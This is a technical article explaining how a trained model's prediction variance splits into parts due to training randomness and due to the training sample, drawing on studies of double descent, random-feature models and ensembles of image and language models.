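# Optimisation variance and sampling variance in trained models, and what ensembles can gain

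## Background: why two training runs give different predictors

The variance of a trained model measures how much its prediction on a given input would vary across training runs. Two runs can differ because they use different samples of training examples, or because training itself involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Practitioners often average the predictions of several models to cancel some of this variation. How much averaging cancels depends on the source of the variation. Whether very large models have little variation left to cancel, as is commonly argued, also depends on the source.

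### One input, many runs

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only the seed, the number that fixes every random choice in the training program, changed between runs. After 64 passes over the data, the average network classified 94.42% of the test images correctly. Accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but the predictions for some individual images often changed. One test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs, and another in 60.7%.

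Networks that missed the first photograph were about as likely as the others to get the second one right. Both photographs came out right in 21.83% of the runs, and independent errors would give 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%. Jordan also cut the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. In this setting, different seeds produced networks of nearly equal quality that made errors on different images. But when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, some seeds gave models that were worse on any test data.

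Language models trained from scratch also differ by seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the next-word probabilities were in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds at each size. The models first became more alike as they all learned overall word frequencies. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart, even as each one got better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. These models are small by current standards, so the trend with size is more informative than the distances.

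*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) gives a notation for the randomness in a trained model's predictions. Let S be the training set, a random draw of n examples, and let O be every other random choice in training. A learning algorithm A produces a trained model A(S, O), whose prediction on an input x is f(x; S, O). This prediction is a single number when S and O are both fixed, and otherwise a random variable with a mean and a variance. Jordan's 60,000 networks are 60,000 draws of O with the same S.

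O can affect a model's predictions even after the model has fitted its data. This can happen in a linear model with more weights than examples. For instance, a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example with input (1, 0) and target 3 fits that example exactly whenever w₁ = 3. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error, moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. On the test input (1, 1) the trained model predicts 3 + w₂, which is 3.2 if the seed started w₂ at 0.2 and 2.5 if it started w₂ at −0.5.

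Neal and colleagues prove the general version. Gradient descent changes a linear model's weights only in directions that the training inputs span. The part of the weights outside that span keeps its starting value and affects predictions on new inputs. If there are p weights and each starts with variance 1/p, this adds variance to the prediction at x equal to the squared length of the part of x outside the span, divided by p. When the training examples determine every weight, the starting point has no effect on the solution. In a neural network, the seed can also affect which of many low points in the training error a run ends up near, whereas a linear model's solutions form one connected set.

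### Noise, bias and variance

For squared error, the expected loss at an input x splits exactly. Write f for the prediction f(x; S, O), f̄ for its average over all training sets and all training randomness, y for the outcome, and ȳ for the average outcome among cases with input x. Then

f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − ȳ) + (ȳ − y).

Square both sides and average over S, O and y. The cross-products vanish: f − f̄ averages to zero by the definition of f̄, ȳ − y averages to zero by the definition of ȳ and is independent of f because the test outcome played no part in training, and f̄ − ȳ is a constant. There remains

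E[(f − y)²] = E[(y − ȳ)²] + (f̄ − ȳ)² + E[(f − f̄)²].

The terms on the right are the noise, which no model can reduce; the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction; and the variance. Averaging over test inputs splits the overall test error into the same three terms.

Suppose, for a made-up example, that a model forecasts a temperature. On days with input x the temperature is 9 or 11 degrees with equal probability, so ȳ = 10 and the noise is 1. Let there be only two possible training sets and two possible seeds, all four combinations equally likely, with these forecasts:

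| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 11 | 15 |
| Training set 2 | 9 | 13 |

The forecasts 11, 15, 9 and 13 average 12, so the squared bias is (12 − 10)² = 4. They deviate from 12 by −1, 3, −3 and 1, so the variance is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives an expected squared error of 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Calculated directly, the expected squared errors of the four forecasts are 2, 26, 2 and 10, which also average 10.

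This split depends on including O in the average. Some analyses instead compute bias and variance for each seed separately, then average the results. In the example, seed 1 then has mean 10 and no bias, seed 2 has mean 14 and a squared bias of 16, and both have a variance of 1. The total is still 10, but the bias accounts for 8 of it and the variance for 1. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, argue against this convention. In the simplified network they solve exactly, the seed-by-seed bias can grow without bound at certain model sizes, whereas the bias with O included in the average falls steadily as the model widens. The latter is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on which training set or seed was drawn.

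Real data sets usually have one label per input, so ȳ cannot be observed directly. Neal and colleagues use the label in its place, so their bias estimate includes any noise. The three-way sum applies to squared error, and the losses common in classification and language modelling need a different treatment.

### Model size and double descent

The textbook view is that bias falls and variance rises as a model gains parameters. For linear regression with p weights and n training examples, with p no larger than n, the variance averaged over the training inputs is (p/n)σ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Each added weight therefore raises the average variance by σ²/n. Stuart Geman and colleagues stated the general conclusion in an influential 1992 paper: "The price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." On this view, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as model size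 grows.

Neal and colleagues show that once p exceeds n, the rank of the training inputs replaces p in the formula. The rank cannot exceed n, so the variance at those inputs stops growing. A model in this range is over-parameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit the training set exactly. The interpolation threshold is the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, place it at about n parameters for a model with one output, and at n times the number of outputs for a classifier with several. They trained small networks on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and saw the threshold at 40,000 parameters, which a network with a single hidden layer reaches at about 50 hidden units.

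As the model grows, its error on new inputs falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The U-shaped curve does not predict this pattern, which is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues showed it on 10,000 digits with a model whose size they could vary freely. At the threshold of 10,000 parameters per class, the classifier had no predictive ability. Larger models did better, and eventually beat the best of the small ones. According to Adlam and Pennington, the peak comes from variance that the data and the training randomness produce jointly.

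The name "double descent" is recent, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the curve to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, reproduce it without a neural network by fitting polynomials to noisy points. Below the threshold, good results depended on choosing the number of terms carefully, while far above it almost any large number worked. But a larger model is not always better, even past the threshold. In the linear regression that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through, as p/n grows without bound, the error approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. Exact accounts of the curve cover only tractable models, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory for deep networks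 as elusive.

A large model is not necessarily over-parameterised. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly, with its roughly one million images in a thousand classes, could require around a billion parameters, more than many networks used on it at the time had. Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised, because their training sets are so big. Results about over-parameterised models may therefore not apply to them without further argument.

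### The random-feature model

Most exact results about ensembles of large models concern the random-feature model. It is a network with one hidden layer whose inner weights stay at their random starting values. To build one, draw p random vectors ω₁ to ωₚ and use each to compute a feature φ(ω, x) of the input. A usual choice is max(0, ω·x), the output of a standard hidden unit. The prediction is a weighted sum,

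f(x) = (1/√p) [θ₁φ(ω₁, x) + … + θₚφ(ωₚ, x)],

and training adjusts only the weights θ. This turns training into linear regression on the features. All of the training randomness O sits in the draw of the ω's.

The fit minimises the squared error on the training set plus a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ ≥ 0. When λ = 0 and p is larger than n, infinitely many choices of θ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the ridgeless fit.

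As p grows, the random features matter less one by one and more as a crowd. By the law of large numbers their effect settles into a fixed function of two inputs, the kernel k(x, x′), which is the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, x′) over all possible ω and acts as a measure of similarity. The predictor that the model approaches is its infinite-width limit:

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ y.

In this formula, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the n training inputs, G is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y lists the training targets. The formula does not contain ω, so the infinitely wide model's prediction no longer depends on O and varies only with the training set.

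*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) illustrates the approach to the infinite-width limit with 100 random-feature models fitted to the same six data points. Every curve passes through the six points, but elsewhere the curves scatter around the infinite-width curve. A single fit also becomes smoother as width increases. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points, the scaled size of the weight vector was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the wider model's curve was visibly smoother.

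A random-feature model keeps its random initial features fixed and learns only how to weight them. A network that learns features also trains its inner weights. In Wilson's example, two faces turned at the same angle can then end up with similar features even though their pixels differ.

Neural networks have infinite-width limits too, and in some of these feature learning disappears. Lavie and colleagues describe a "lazy" case in which, under the standard scaling, the weights of a very wide network barely move from their starting values and training becomes regression with a fixed kernel. In the "rich" case, the features keep adapting to the task. The scale of the starting weights and the learning rate, relative to the width, determine which case applies. Exact results for random features describe lazy networks closely and rich ones much more loosely, and Dern and colleagues caution that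 such models cannot fully explain how neural networks behave.

### What an ensemble has to work with

The simplest ensemble consists of K models, called members, trained on the same S with different seeds. Its prediction is the average of the members' predictions. In the temperature example, an ensemble of both seeds forecasts 13 after training set 1 and 11 after training set 2, so its forecast still depends on the training set but no longer on the seed.

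*Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to classification tasks, states the usual conclusion in general terms. In its analysis, as an over-parameterised ensemble grows, the variance due to training randomness vanishes, but the variance due to sampling the data remains. The benefit can be large where single runs are erratic. Some of the paper's runs with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, failed outright, and ensembles needed at least three members on one task and seven on another to avoid a failed result.

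These gains require that training randomness still changes the predictions. It does not in the infinite-width random-feature model, and Neal and colleagues found that its effect declined as they widened small networks past the threshold. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on which part of the variance averaging can remove, and on whether that part remains in very large models.

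## Splitting the variance into optimisation and sampling parts

In the temperature example, two training sets and two seeds together gave a variance of 5. To find how much each source contributes to such a total, Neal and colleagues first hold the training set fixed.

### Two definitions and their sum

Let m(S) be the average prediction at input x over all training randomness, for one training set S:

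m(S) = E_O[f(x; S, O)].

This is what an ensemble of infinitely many members trained on S would predict. Neal and colleagues define two variances around it:

optimisation variance = E_S[Var_O(f | S)],

sampling variance = Var_S(m(S)).

Optimisation variance is the variance over seeds on a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. Sampling variance is the variance across training sets of m(S), which is averaged over seeds and so does not depend on O.

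The law of total variance says that the two add up to the total. The proof starts by splitting the deviation of a single prediction from the overall mean f̄:

f − f̄ = (f − m(S)) + (m(S) − f̄).

Squaring both sides and averaging over S and O gives

E[(f − f̄)²] = E[(f − m(S))²] + 2E[(f − m(S))(m(S) − f̄)] + E[(m(S) − f̄)²].

Now hold S fixed and look at the middle term. The factor m(S) − f̄ is a constant, and f − m(S) averages to zero over O, by the definition of m(S). The product therefore averages to zero for every training set, and the middle term vanishes. In the left-hand term of the sum, the average over O for a fixed S is Var_O(f | S), and the average over S then gives the optimisation variance. In the last term, m(S) has mean f̄ over training sets, so the term equals the sampling variance. Hence

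Var(f) = E_S[Var_O(f | S)] + Var_S(m(S)).

For the temperature forecasts, the calculation needs only the mean and variance of each row:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean over seeds | Variance over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Training set 2 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 4 |

The optimisation variance is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The row means, 13 and 11, each differ from the overall mean of 12 by 1, so the sampling variance is 1 and the total is 5 as before. If training set 2 had instead given a forecast of 11 with both seeds, its row mean would still be 11 and the sampling variance would still be 1, but the optimisation variance would drop to (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Estimating optimisation variance from a single training set can therefore be misleading, because the seed may matter much more on some training sets than on others. Conditioning first on the seed instead of the training set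 would generally give a different split.

In the linear model with more weights than examples, the optimisation variance comes from the random starting weights and the sampling variance comes from the noise in the labels. At input x, the sampling variance is σ²xᵀΣ⁺x, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, X is the table of training inputs, Σ = XᵀX, and Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ. The optimisation variance is zero at the training inputs, because the starting weights affect predictions only for inputs with a component outside the span of the training inputs. Neal and colleagues redraw only the labels in this calculation but redraw whole examples in their experiments, so the sampling variance in the experiments also includes the effect of varying the inputs.

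### Estimating the parts from a grid of runs

An experimenter can train only a finite number of networks, and so can only estimate both parts. One way is to use a nested design, training k networks with fresh seeds on each of M training sets and putting their predictions at a given input into a table with one row per training set.

Within a row only the seed varies, so the sample variance of row i, with divisor k − 1, is an unbiased estimate of Var_O(f | Sᵢ). The average of these row variances, W, is an unbiased estimate of the optimisation variance.

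The obvious estimate of the sampling variance is B, the variance of the M row means with divisor M − 1. It is too large. The mean of k predictions is not exactly m(Sᵢ), because k seeds are only a sample of the possible seeds. The error has variance Var_O(f | Sᵢ)/k, and it averages to zero on every training set, so it adds to the scatter of the row means without cancelling any of it:

E[B] = sampling variance + (optimisation variance)/k.

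The correction is to subtract the excess, using W as the estimate of optimisation variance:

estimated sampling variance = B − W/k.

The excess can be large. Suppose the temperature model had many possible seeds and training sets, but still had an optimisation variance of 4 and a sampling variance of 1. With two seeds per training set, B would average 1 + 4/2 = 3, three times the true sampling variance. With ten seeds it would average 1.4, and with a hundred, 1.04. The table above needed no correction because its two seeds were the only possible ones. When the sampling variance is small, the corrected estimate can be negative at a single input, but this is less likely after averaging over many test inputs.

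Extra seeds do not make up for having too few training sets. If the row means follow a normal distribution, the standard error of B is √(2/(M − 1)) times its expected value, or 47% with ten training sets. Averaging over test inputs reduces this error, but by less than it would if the errors at different inputs were independent, because the predictions at every input come from models trained on the same ten sets.

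### How the two parts change with width

Neal and colleagues made these measurements on fully connected networks with one hidden layer, whose width they varied. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), a version of MNIST with 100 training examples, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and a regression task with 80 noisy points from a sine curve. The networks had no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. Training generally continued long after a network had fitted all its examples, for 500 passes over the full MNIST data and 10,000 over the small version.

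They created new training sets by bootstrapping, drawing n examples with replacement from the original n. To estimate the total variance, they trained 50 networks at each width, each on a different bootstrap set. To estimate the optimisation and sampling parts, they used ten training sets and ten seeds on each, for a total of 100 networks per width.

Total variance and bias both fell as the networks widened on every task, contrary to the textbook trade-off. Optimisation variance was considerable in narrow networks and fell steadily once the networks were over-parameterised, while sampling variance rose slowly with width and then levelled off. Most of the remaining variance in the widest networks was therefore sampling variance. The networks trained on the sine curve show the overall trend clearly, as 100 fitted curves varied widely at a width of 15 and were much more alike at a width of 10,000.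 Neal and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the variance due to the starting weights tends to zero as parameters are added.

The finite number of seeds cannot explain the rise in sampling variance. With ten seeds per training set, an uncorrected estimate of sampling variance is too high by a tenth of the optimisation variance. Past the interpolation threshold, this excess shrinks as width grows, so it would make the rise look smaller.

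The result on 100 examples is more fragile because it depends on the step size, which sets how far each training update moves the weights. Variance fell with width when Neal and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each width. When they gave every network the same step size of 0.01, variance followed a U-shaped curve and bias no longer fell steadily. They argue that the tuned comparison is fairer because a shared step size suits some widths better than others. Variance also fell with width under two other training methods, gradient descent on the whole training set at once and LBFGS, a more powerful optimiser.

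Adding layers had a different effect from widening them. In plain fully connected networks, total variance rose roughly in proportion to depth, but networks of more than 20 layers were very slow to train and bias did not fall steadily, so the comparison was not clean. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the next layers, made deeper networks trainable but did not remove these problems. The cleanest comparison used starting weights chosen to let signals pass through many layers without growing or fading. Bias then fell with depth while variance rose slowly, and test error rose by only about 0.1 percentage points between 25 and 200 layers. The depth experiments measured only total variance, so they do not show whether the increase came from optimisation or sampling.

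### The evidence behind the textbook view

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, had clear evidence for the textbook bias-variance trade-off in two older methods, nearest-neighbour averaging and kernel smoothing, but weaker evidence in neural networks. The mismatch between their claim and their network results led Neal and colleagues to run new experiments. Neal (2019) goes through the original curves one by one in the master's thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*.

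In their main network experiment, Geman and colleagues used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as 16 × 16 black-and-white images. They flipped a fifth of the pixels at random to make the task harder, kept 600 digits for testing, and trained on sets of 200 from the other 600. Each network had one hidden layer of up to 24 units. For each size, they picked the number of training steps that gave the lowest total error, and most points on the curve average 50 runs. They concluded that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", but noted a dip in variance for the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. According to Neal, variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the graph, which is too much to call a dip.

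A parameter count supports this reading. Each hidden unit had 257 incoming weights, including one for a constant input, and each of the ten outputs had one weight per hidden unit plus a constant, so a network with h hidden units had 267h + 10 parameters. By the rule Belkin and colleagues used, 200 examples and ten outputs put the interpolation threshold at about 2,000 parameters, or between seven and eight hidden units. Most of the curve therefore lies in the over-parameterised range, where Neal and colleagues later found that variance falls. The match is only suggestive, because early stopping kept the networks from fitting their training sets fully.

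Geman and colleagues' other network experiments gave more mixed results. They trained networks to tell whether a point lies above or below a sine curve, using 100 fresh training sets of 100 points each. In one version of the task the point's position determined its class exactly, and in the other a random shift of the point before classification made some labels ambiguous. Neal interprets the results on the exact version as showing a fall in variance between about 7 and 15 hidden units. Over-parameterisation cannot explain that fall, because a network with 15 hidden units has only 61 parameters for 100 examples. On the ambiguous version, Geman and colleagues found that variance rose with the number of hidden units and that a single unit gave the lowest total error, which agrees with the textbook view in the range where that view applies. Their networks showed a rise in one setting and at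 least a partial fall in two others, which is weak evidence for a general rule about neural networks.

Their design could not separate optimisation variance from sampling variance, because each run had a new training set and new random starting weights. Their variance therefore combines the effects of data and seed.

### What bootstrap sets leave out

Sampling variance is defined over training sets drawn afresh from the population, while bootstrap sets are all resampled from one dataset. The chance that a given example never appears in n draws with replacement is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for large n. A bootstrap set therefore contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than once. On CIFAR-10 that is about 31,600 distinct images out of 50,000. About 63% of the distinct images in one bootstrap set also appear in any other.

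For many classical statistics, the repeated examples in a bootstrap set do little harm, because they carry extra weight and the spread across bootstrap sets is close to the spread across freshly drawn sets. But a model that fits its training set exactly may learn little from seeing an example twice. In the extreme case of the ridgeless fit, duplicates make no difference, because the fit depends only on the distinct points it passes through.

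A simple average shows how large the error could be. The average of n fresh values has variance σ²/n. Suppose someone instead averages only the distinct values in a bootstrap set. Having fewer values would alone raise the variance to about 1.58σ²/n, but all the sets come from the same n values, and this overlap cuts the variance to 37% of that, or about 0.58σ²/n. The experiment would then miss about two-fifths of the sampling variance. The size of the error for neural networks is unclear, but the example gives a reason to expect that bootstrap experiments understate sampling variance in models that fit their data exactly. Having fewer distinct examples may also inflate the optimisation variance, if the seed matters more when there is less data to determine the prediction.

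Geman and colleagues had a similar problem in their digit experiments, because two random training sets of 200 examples drawn from the same 600 share a third of their examples on average. Their sine-curve experiments avoided this because a computer could generate as many new examples as they wanted.

Splitting the data into separate halves avoids the overlap. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, divided the CIFAR-10 training images into two sets of 25,000 and trained one network on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions at an input is an unbiased estimate of the variance there. They averaged this estimate over three random splits, so each network size needed only six training runs. The estimate describes training sets of 25,000 examples, and variance at 50,000 is probably lower. The method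 was fairly precise, with variance estimates differing by about 3% when they divided the data into two parts and repeated the measurement on each.

### Later measurements on modern networks

Yang and colleagues measured the total variance of ResNets, a family of deep image networks with skip connections, at widths from an eighth of the usual size to four times it. As width increased, variance rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, other data sets and a different loss function. It also fits the results of Neal and colleagues, whose curves mostly fall, with an early hump in some. In most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, bias was much larger than variance, so the hump hardly showed in the test error. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, variance grew enough for test error to follow the double-descent curve.

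Their comparison of ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers also agrees with the earlier depth results. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, though the variance differed by only about 0.01.

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, trained 50 networks at each of eight sizes on bootstrap sets of CIFAR-10, with a new seed for each network. Variance again rose and then fell as size increased, while bias kept falling. The smaller sizes differ in width and the larger ones in depth, so the experiment does not separate the effects of width and depth. In large networks, variance was roughly proportional to squared bias across correctly classified images, so the seed and the data mattered most on those images where the average prediction was furthest from the label. The smallest networks did not show this pattern.

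The finding that total variance falls in wide networks has held up well, but neither of these groups split the total. The finding that sampling variance dominates in wide networks has held up less well. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran a nested experiment on four tasks: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a small network on top of a pretrained one for 900 images of skin lesions, and a small pretrained language model adapted to sorting news articles. They made 25 versions of each training set and trained 25 networks on each version, except for ImageNet, where they made 10 versions and trained 10 networks on each.

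Their measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. The measure is zero when all networks agree and grows as their disagreement increases. Like the variance, it splits exactly into a part due to seeds on a fixed training set and a part due to differences between training sets.

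The seed part was larger in all four tasks. The table gives the ratio of the data part to the seed part, estimated as the slope of a line fitted through the test examples. The last column gives this ratio roughly corrected for the limited number of seeds. When networks differ only slightly, the entropy measure behaves like a weighted variance, so the excess in B applies here too. Jain and Bates used plain averages with as many training sets as seeds. With k of each, the ratio would be about 1/k even if the data had no effect.

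| Task | Seeds per training set | Data part ÷ seed part | After subtracting 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 25 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| News articles | 25 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Neal and colleagues found the opposite in their wide networks, where sampling variance was the larger part. Several differences could contribute, including the resampling method. Jain and Bates gave every example a random weight instead of leaving some out, so each network still saw all the data. An over-parameterised network can fit every example whatever its weight, so reweighting may change its predictions less than new data would. Jain and Bates repeated the experiment with other kinds of weights and other training-set sizes and report that the conclusion held, so the weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all of these resampling schemes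 reuse a single data set, and disjoint training sets would be a stronger test.

The measure also matters, because entropy gives more weight than squared error to changes in the probability of unlikely classes. The networks differ too, since a ResNet-18 of ordinary width has many layers and may be far from the very wide single-layer networks in which the optimisation part had shrunk most. The data part was largest on the skin lesions, which had only 900 examples, and one would expect the particular sample to matter most when the data set is small.

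Jain and Bates also trained an ensemble on the full, unweighted data for each task. Disagreement between its members was 84% to 98% as large as the seed part measured on the reweighted sets, so resampling inflated the seed part only modestly.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) calls the same two sources data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty. According to Jain and Bates, that paper also found that the training procedure often contributes more than the data in regression tasks. So which part dominates seems to depend on the network and the task. It is less certain that the optimisation part shrinks with width in modern architectures than that the total does, because Jain and Bates tested only one network size per task.

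For language models trained from scratch, the available figures measure only the variation due to the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 across five runs with different seeds, each training a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This measures variation in the models' overall quality, which can be small even when individual predictions differ a lot, as they did for Jordan's image classifiers. Estimating sampling variance would require training more models on fresh text, with several seeds for each new sample.

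## Which random choices in training count, and how much each matters

The seed usually sets every random choice in training at once, so the measurements so far do not separate the effects of those choices. They also do not establish which variance counts as O and which as S. The distinction matters because an ensemble trained on one dataset can average over O but not over S.

### What falls under training randomness

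Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list five sources of randomness in training. The program draws the starting weights at random. It feeds in the examples in small batches and usually reshuffles them before each pass through the data. Data augmentation flips or crops each training image at random. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Finally, the low-level software that runs the calculations on a graphics processor trades exact repeatability for speed, so the same operation can give slightly different results each time (a difference of 0.003% in one test). No seed controls this last source, so two runs with the same seed can still differ unless the programmer switches it off, which slows the program by about 15%.

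A random choice belongs to O, not to sampling, if someone could redraw it without collecting new data. Starting weights, example order, dropout and rounding errors all qualify. So does augmentation, because every flipped picture is made from a picture already in S.

In bagging, each member trains on its own bootstrap resample. This resampling is also part of O, because it only reuses an existing dataset. Neal and colleagues counted the same operation as a draw of S, because they used it as a stand-in for fresh training sets.

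### Two hard cases

Language models are often trained on their text only once, and a run may stop before it reaches the end of the corpus. If it does, the seed that shuffles the corpus also determines which examples the model is trained on. This choice belongs to O if S is the whole collected corpus, but if S is only the text used in training, each seed draws a new S.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model averages n numbers picked at random from a corpus of N numbers, which are themselves a random draw from a population with variance σ². The total variance is σ²/n, of which σ²/n − σ²/N comes from the shuffle and σ²/N from the corpus. If the corpus is ten times as long as the run, nine-tenths of the variance comes from the shuffle, and an ensemble whose members read different parts of the corpus can average it away. If the run covers the whole corpus, the shuffle contributes nothing.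 From here on, S means the collected corpus.

Runs trained on the same text can differ in how it is split into sequences, as well as in its order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The software shuffled whole documents before cutting them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so each seed produced its own set of sequences. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs, but answers to individual multiple-choice questions varied much more. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance level, was only about 0.5 between seeds.

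The other hard case is an ensemble whose members all start from one pretrained checkpoint and differ only in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The pretraining seed belongs to O, because someone could pretrain again on the same corpus, but the ensemble never redraws it. Write O₁ for the randomness in pretraining and O₂ for the randomness in fine-tuning. The law of total variance, with S fixed, gives

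Var_O(f | S) = Var_O₁(E_O₂[f | S, O₁]) + E_O₁[Var_O₂(f | S, O₁)].

The first term on the right is the variance due to the pretraining seed. All members share the error from that seed, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Only the second term measures variation within the ensemble. Two of the four tasks in Jain and Bates's experiment used pretrained networks, so the seed variance they measured on those tasks excludes any contribution from the pretraining seed.

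The second term is often small. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, changed one copy's weights slightly, and trained both copies with identical random choices. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable under such changes than randomly initialised ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and for some language models more pretraining reduced stability. Fine-tuning results can also vary a lot between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger.

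### Why the sources do not add up

Summers and Dinneen tested whether each source of randomness contributes its own share of the variance, so that switching one off would remove that share. For each source, they trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. They measured how often two networks classified a test image differently, and how much accuracy rose when they averaged two networks' predictions.

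| What varied between runs | Disagreement | Gain from averaging two |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Example order | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| Low-level software | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 points |

Rounding differences alone had nearly the same effect as all the sources of variation together. The pattern was the same in a small language model, where disagreement was 17.3% when only the starting weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar operations varied, and 17.4% when both did.

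Jordan repeated the experiment with 4,000 runs per setting and separate seeds for starting weights, example order and augmentation. The result depended on how long training lasted. After 4 passes through the data, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 when all three sources did. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier studies disagreed about whether starting weights or example order matters more, and differences in training length may explain part of that disagreement.

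Much smaller changes can make two training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen altered one weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows. The accuracy of the altered and unaltered networks differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001, and after 128 passes the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect. In a long run, training amplifies almost any early difference until the two networks disagree about as often as networks trained from different seeds. This does not happen in a linear model with a single best solution. When Jordan repeatedly trained one on the same images, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points.

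A short calculation shows why the separate effects add up to more than the total. For two sources a and b, the variance splits into a part due to a, a part due to b, and a part due to their combination:

Var(f) = V_a + V_b + V_ab.

Varying a while holding b fixed gives V_a + V_ab on average, and varying b while holding a fixed gives V_b + V_ab, so adding the two counts V_ab twice. Suppose a forecast is 12 + 2ab, where coin tosses set a and b to 1 or −1. Varying a alone moves the forecast between 10 and 14, a variance of 4. Varying b alone also gives 4, and so does varying both, because all the variance is V_ab. Long training runs are close to this extreme, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the optimisation variance comes from the starting weights. Varying any one source is enough to make an ensemble, but removing the variance requires fixing all of them.

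Although data augmentation adds randomness to training, it can lower the variance between runs. Jordan trained one group of networks without augmentation and another with augmentation on a fifth of the training images. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but the networks without augmentation varied 3.5 times as much between runs. Averaging many of them raised accuracy to 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for the other group. It is unclear why augmentation has this effect.

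### Starting weights and data order in language models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, five language models that differed in both starting weights and data order had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. In two more sets of five runs, the standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs per set are too few to distinguish these figures. The ensemble results are more informative. Varying either source alone gave most of the reduction in loss that averaging achieved when both varied, and data order gave slightly more than starting weights.

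In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that read text one byte at a time. They measured the spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their ensemble. Changing both the data order and the starting weights gave a spread only about 4% larger on average than changing the starting weights alone.

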